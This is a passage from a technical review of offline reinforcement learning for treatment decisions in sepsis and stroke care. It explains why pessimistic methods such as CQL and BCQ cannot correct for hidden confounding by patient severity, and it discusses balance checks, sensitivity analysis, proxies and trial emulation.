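| Without pessimism, Q-learning departs much further from recorded practice | Sepsis, ventilation and diabetes records | Yes |
| CQL has a higher estimated value than plain Q-learning | Reward | No. DQN led with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL came first most often with the survival reward |
| Learned policies beat random treatment | Reward and scoring method | Not reliably |
| Reinforcement learning beats a clone | Reward and scoring method | Not reliably |
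| Steps of 1 or 2 hours work best | Model of the doctors' choices | Only with the similar-patients model, and by a small margin |
| Discounting by the minute changes the learned policy | CQL and IQL | Yes, but the average discount changed too |
| A policy learned with IQL has a higher FQE score than clinicians | Three sepsis databases and one insulin dataset | Yes, but on eICU the lead was less than half that on MIMIC-III |

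The first conclusion is the most secure because researchers can check it by comparing recommendations with recorded treatments. The others depend on estimated values. In *Position*, such estimates were sometimes higher for random treatment than for doctors' treatment, so a conclusion that holds across several datasets could still reflect an error the studies share.

### What a report must state

A reader can compare two studies only if both give enough detail to separate the effect of pessimism from the effects of the other choices. A report should state:

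- the database and its version, the rules for selecting patients, how many those rules excluded, and mortality both in hospital and at a fixed date such as 90 days;
- the measurements in the state, whether it includes recent doses, and whether any filled-in value uses a later reading;
- the length of the window, whether the measurements come before the treatment, and the discount factor per hour as well as per decision;
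- the full reward formula and the average recorded return, so that readers can spot impossible scores;
- the value of α or the threshold, every other value tried, and how large an advantage a treatment with a 5% share would need;
- scores for the same method without pessimism, a clone, the most common treatment in each state, no treatment and random treatment;
- the scoring method and its settings, the model of the clinicians' choices, the ESS for each policy, and the variation between training runs and between splits of the data;
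- the score that the method gives to the clinicians' own policy, next to the return their patients actually had.

Researchers using MIMIC can also publish the code that selects patients and prepares their data, as Huang et al. and Frost and Harris did. Others can then change one choice at a time and rerun the comparison.

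## Can pessimism correct for sicker patients getting stronger treatment?

Doctors tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die whatever they receive. If the recorded state leaves out how sick each patient was, these deaths make the treatment look worse than it is. Severity is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is.

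Pessimism is meant for chance errors, which shrink as the number of patients grows. The bias from confounding doesn't shrink, because doctors choose treatments for the additional patients in the same way.

### A useful drug that looks deadly

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same recorded state, half are severely ill, but the records don't include severity. A drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 8% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

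| | Given the drug | Expected deaths | Not given the drug | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Mild | 50 | 2.5 (5%) | 450 | 36 (8%) |
| All | 500 | 182.5 (36.5%) | 500 | 61 (12.2%) |

The drug helps both groups. Mortality would be 22.5% if everyone received it and 29% if nobody did. But in the records, mortality is 36.5% with the drug and 12.2% without it, because nine in ten of the treated patients were severely ill. A method that relies on the recorded rates will withhold the drug from everyone and predict that this halves the doctors' overall mortality of 24.4%, when it would raise mortality to 29%.

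None of the pessimistic methods described so far repairs this. Doctors chose each option for half the patients, so CQL demands no extra advantage from either, and withholding the drug ranks first at any α. Both options pass every BCQ threshold. SPIBB finds 500 patients behind each estimate and also withholds the drug. The lower confidence bound (LCB) gets worse as patients are added to the records, as these 95% Hoeffding bounds on survival show:

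| Patients per option | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 70.5% |
| 500 | 58.0% | 82.3% |
| 50,000 | 63.0% | 87.3% |
| True survival if everyone got this option | 77.5% | 71.0% |

With 50 patients, the margin is just wide enough to keep the lower bound for withholding the drug below the true value, but with 500 the bound is 11 points too high. Adding more patients shrinks the margin further without correcting the error in the estimate.

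Off-policy evaluation is wrong in the same way. Weighted importance sampling estimates a mortality of 12.2% for the policy of never using the drug, with an effective sample size of 500 out of 1,000. The method even passes the check of reproducing the doctors' recorded mortality, since the average of 36.5% and 12.2% is 24.4%.

A policy that clones the doctors' decisions would do less harm here than one that withholds the drug from everyone, because it ignores outcomes. It has no data on severity, so it would give the drug to a random half of the patients. Overall, 25.8% of patients would die, which is more than under the doctors. A very strong penalty amounts to cloning, so it would bring a learned policy close to this result.

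Pessimism can still help when confounding makes a treatment that doctors rarely choose look better than it is. Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which excluding rare treatments would probably have prevented. Pessimism doesn't provide this protection when both treatments are common.

### Sepsis policies that hold back treatment

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes this bias in policies learned from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. The method sorted patients into 200 states and chose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. When patients with and without septic shock share a state, the healthier ones receive less treatment and survive more often, so the learned policy favours less treatment for everyone in that state.

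They changed the states to reduce the bias. First, they added the fluids and vasopressors each patient had received over the previous 12 hours, because two patients with the same blood pressure are in very different condition if only one needs a drug to maintain it. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of measurements that correlated most strongly with the doctors' treatment, the patients' survival and whether they had sepsis or septic shock. They grouped patients with similar values on the five strongest combinations into the same state.

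Without the weighting, patients in septic shock received much higher vasopressor doses than other patients in the same state, so doctors were acting on something the states had missed. With the weighting, doses within a state were much more similar. This is evidence that the weighting improved the states, but Liu and colleagues could not show that patients would do better under the resulting policy. Even with the weighting, their policy was closer to minimal treatment than to the clinicians' decisions for both fluids and vasopressors. Either some confounding remained or doctors were treating too aggressively. The weighting uses only what is in the chart, so it can't correct for signs of severity that nobody recorded.

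The study also shows that a high confidence level can mislead. Using 100 bootstrap samples, the method rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' decisions as worse than its own, with 99% confidence. But Liu and colleagues point out that the bootstrap can't detect biases in the data. In the drug example, the method would reject treatment with equally high confidence.

### Are the treated and untreated patients comparable?

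Researchers outside reinforcement learning often check for covariate balance before they trust a treatment comparison. They weight each patient by one divided by the estimated probability of the treatment she received. If severity were recorded in the drug example, each treated severe patient would be weighted by 1/0.9 and each treated mild patient by 10. The 450 severe and 50 mild patients would then count as 500 of each. The untreated group would balance in the same way, and comparing the two groups would give the true mortality rates of 22.5% and 29%.

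Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis task. They trained models to predict the doctors' choices and compared weighted patients who had received different treatment sequences. The differences exceeded 0.25, the usual limit for acceptable balance.

That failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the limit comes from studies that divide the difference between groups by the spread among patients, whereas Spear and colleagues divide it by its standard error. On their scale, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 between groups drawn from the same population. They acknowledge that the limit may not apply to their measure.

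They therefore also checked whether weighting made the groups more alike. On test patients, it did so for only the first two of up to 18 decisions. When they reduced the 25 treatments to five levels of fluid, it did so for the first four decisions. After that, the weights varied so much that the comparison became mostly noise. Capping the weights makes this check useless in long stays, because once every patient's weight reaches the cap, all patients count equally, just as they would without weighting.

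Spear and colleagues argue that nobody can call the conclusions of existing sepsis studies statistically robust. They think either the studies have a high risk of bias, from hidden confounding or a poor model of the doctors' choices, or the available balance checks are too noisy for so many decisions.

Passing the check would not rule out hidden confounding either. Spear and colleagues present it as a test for hidden confounding, but a correct model of the doctors' choices given the recorded measurements will balance those measurements even if a hidden one remains unbalanced. The treated and untreated patients could match perfectly on age while nine in ten of the treated were severely ill.

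### A gain in stroke care that disappears

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied a case in which severity was recorded, using data from 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. Policies chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main reward depended on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

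Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave a CQL policy a small advantage over the physicians. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 measurements taken before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The advantage shrank:

| Reward | Gain over physicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
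| Both parts adjusted for prognosis | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year outcome | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year outcome adjusted for prognosis | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167, so even the 0.0101 gain is only 0.06 of a point. At three months, the adjusted formula also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting for prognosis. The one-year comparison isolates that effect better, because both versions use the same outcome and differ only in what they subtract from it.

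Rhee argues that the unadjusted reward measures how sick patients were at the start as well as how well treatment worked. But with exact scoring, subtracting a prediction made before treatment would lower every policy's average by the same amount and leave the gain unchanged. The gain shrank, which suggests that the FQE estimate included differences in prognosis as part of the policy's effect. Alternatively, some of the 743 predictors may have influenced the doctors but not been among the 421 measurements in the policy's state.

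More pessimism did not produce a reliable gain. In an earlier comparison of methods, Rhee ran CQL with five values of α from 0.5 to 8, and every interval included zero. The intervals for the reported BCQ policy and the clone also included zero. IQL scored below the physicians.

### Richer histories

The most direct way to address this problem is to record more of what doctors know. A longer history can help because earlier treatments reflect how sick doctors judged the patient to be. This assumes that the chart contains some trace of everything that influenced the choice of treatment. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested the idea on clinical records by using a 12-hour treatment history.

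A more complete state reduces confounding but leaves less data on some treatment choices. With severity recorded, the drug example has only 50 untreated severe patients and 50 treated mild ones per thousand. The outcomes now favour the drug in both groups, but BCQ with a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it for mild cases because only 10% of them received it. CQL would choose the drug for mild cases only with α below about 0.7.

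### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to find the hidden factor. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains, the researcher assumes a limit on its influence and calculates the range of policy values that remain possible. In the drug example, the recorded odds of treatment are even. If a hidden factor could multiply or divide those odds by up to the amount in the first column, the records would allow these mortality rates:

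| Limit on the change in odds | Nobody gets the drug | Everybody gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 12% | 37% |
| 2 | 9–18% | 27–52% |
| 3 | 8–24% | 24–58% |
| 9 | 7–51% | 20–65% |

Severity changes the odds by a factor of 9, so only the last row's assumption is correct, but its ranges are too wide to guide treatment. Someone who assumed a limit of 2 would conclude that the drug is harmful. The records can't show which limit is right, so choosing one takes medical knowledge of what doctors see and how strongly they respond to it.

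The ranges also widen with each decision. If the estimated odds of treatment are even, an error of a factor of 2 in those odds can make a patient's weight too small by a factor of 1.5. Over 14 such decisions, the weight can be too small by a factor of almost 300.

Rhee applied a simpler sensitivity measure to the stroke records, the E-value, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37. This is less reassuring than it sounds because Rhee's approximate formula divides the gain by its standard error. The E-value therefore grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the confounding is just as strong.

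### Being pessimistic about the hidden factor

At least two explanations fit the drug's records exactly. Either there is no hidden factor and the drug kills patients, or doctors are responding to severity that the records don't show and the drug saves lives.

| Policy | Mortality if the drug kills | Mortality if it saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 12.2% | 29.0% |
| Always give the drug | 36.5% | 22.5% |
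| Leave the choice to doctors | 24.4% | 24.4% |

A rule that minimises the worst possible mortality leaves the choice to the doctors. If it can't, it withholds the drug, so pessimism about hidden factors can still lead to the wrong treatment. Pessimism is mainly useful for showing when the records don't justify replacing the doctors' judgement.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, turned this idea into a penalty. They train several models that each fit the records but make different assumptions about a hidden factor. Where the models disagree about a treatment's value, the method lowers its training target *y*:

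$$\tilde y = y - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\left[Q_w(s,a)\right]$$

*Q<sub>w</sub>* is the Q-value under model *w*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simulated sepsis task, adding patients did not reduce disagreement among the models, but stronger confounding increased it. The penalty works only if the set of models includes one close to the truth.

Pace and colleagues also tested it on more than 33,000 real intensive-care stays. They hid up to 14 variables, including age, weight and diagnoses, from the learning methods. They then used those variables to score the policies by doubly robust evaluation, where a higher score is better.

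| Hidden variables | BCQ | Clone | CQL | CQL with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 58.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

CQL's lead over the clone vanished once age was hidden. Some of the decline is not due to confounding, since a policy that doesn't know a patient's age has less information to use. The new penalty raised scores by about 2 to 3 points over ordinary CQL. But these scores correct only for the variables that Pace and colleagues chose to hide, because no score can correct for a factor that was never recorded.

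Pace and colleagues also warn that longer histories don't remove confounding. They can reveal part of a hidden factor, but they also increase the difference between the histories a learned policy produces and the recorded ones.

### Proxies and instruments

A proxy is a recorded sign of the hidden factor, such as a nurse's decision to check a patient more often. With suitable proxies, researchers can estimate a treatment's effect without measuring severity, but they must assume that the proxies carry enough information about it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a proxy-based method on a simulated dosing problem in which the best dose depended on a patient's hidden sensitivity. The method beat standard learning, and by a wider margin when confounding was stronger. However, the designers of the simulation could make sure that a good proxy existed.

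*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) combines such an adjustment with pessimism. It uses "bridge functions" to correct for the hidden factor. The method then collects all the bridge functions that the limited data can't rule out and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across them is highest. Pessimism handles only the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

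An instrument changes which treatment patients receive, is unrelated to their prognosis, and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument, using data from 6,458 stroke patients with atrial fibrillation. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but 10 of 28 patient characteristics also varied with it. Hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants evidently differed in other ways, so Rhee rejected the estimate as unreliable.

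### Emulating a trial

In target trial emulation, researchers specify the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and how to measure the outcome. They then reproduce the trial as closely as possible from the records. Fixing the start of follow-up prevents some common errors, such as crediting a treatment with the time a patient had to survive to receive it.

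Spear and colleagues say that no reinforcement-learning study of sepsis treatment or of taking patients off ventilators had used this framework. It would make the comparison clearer, but it still needs records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. A real trial doesn't need those records, because random assignment separates treatment from severity even if no one measured severity.
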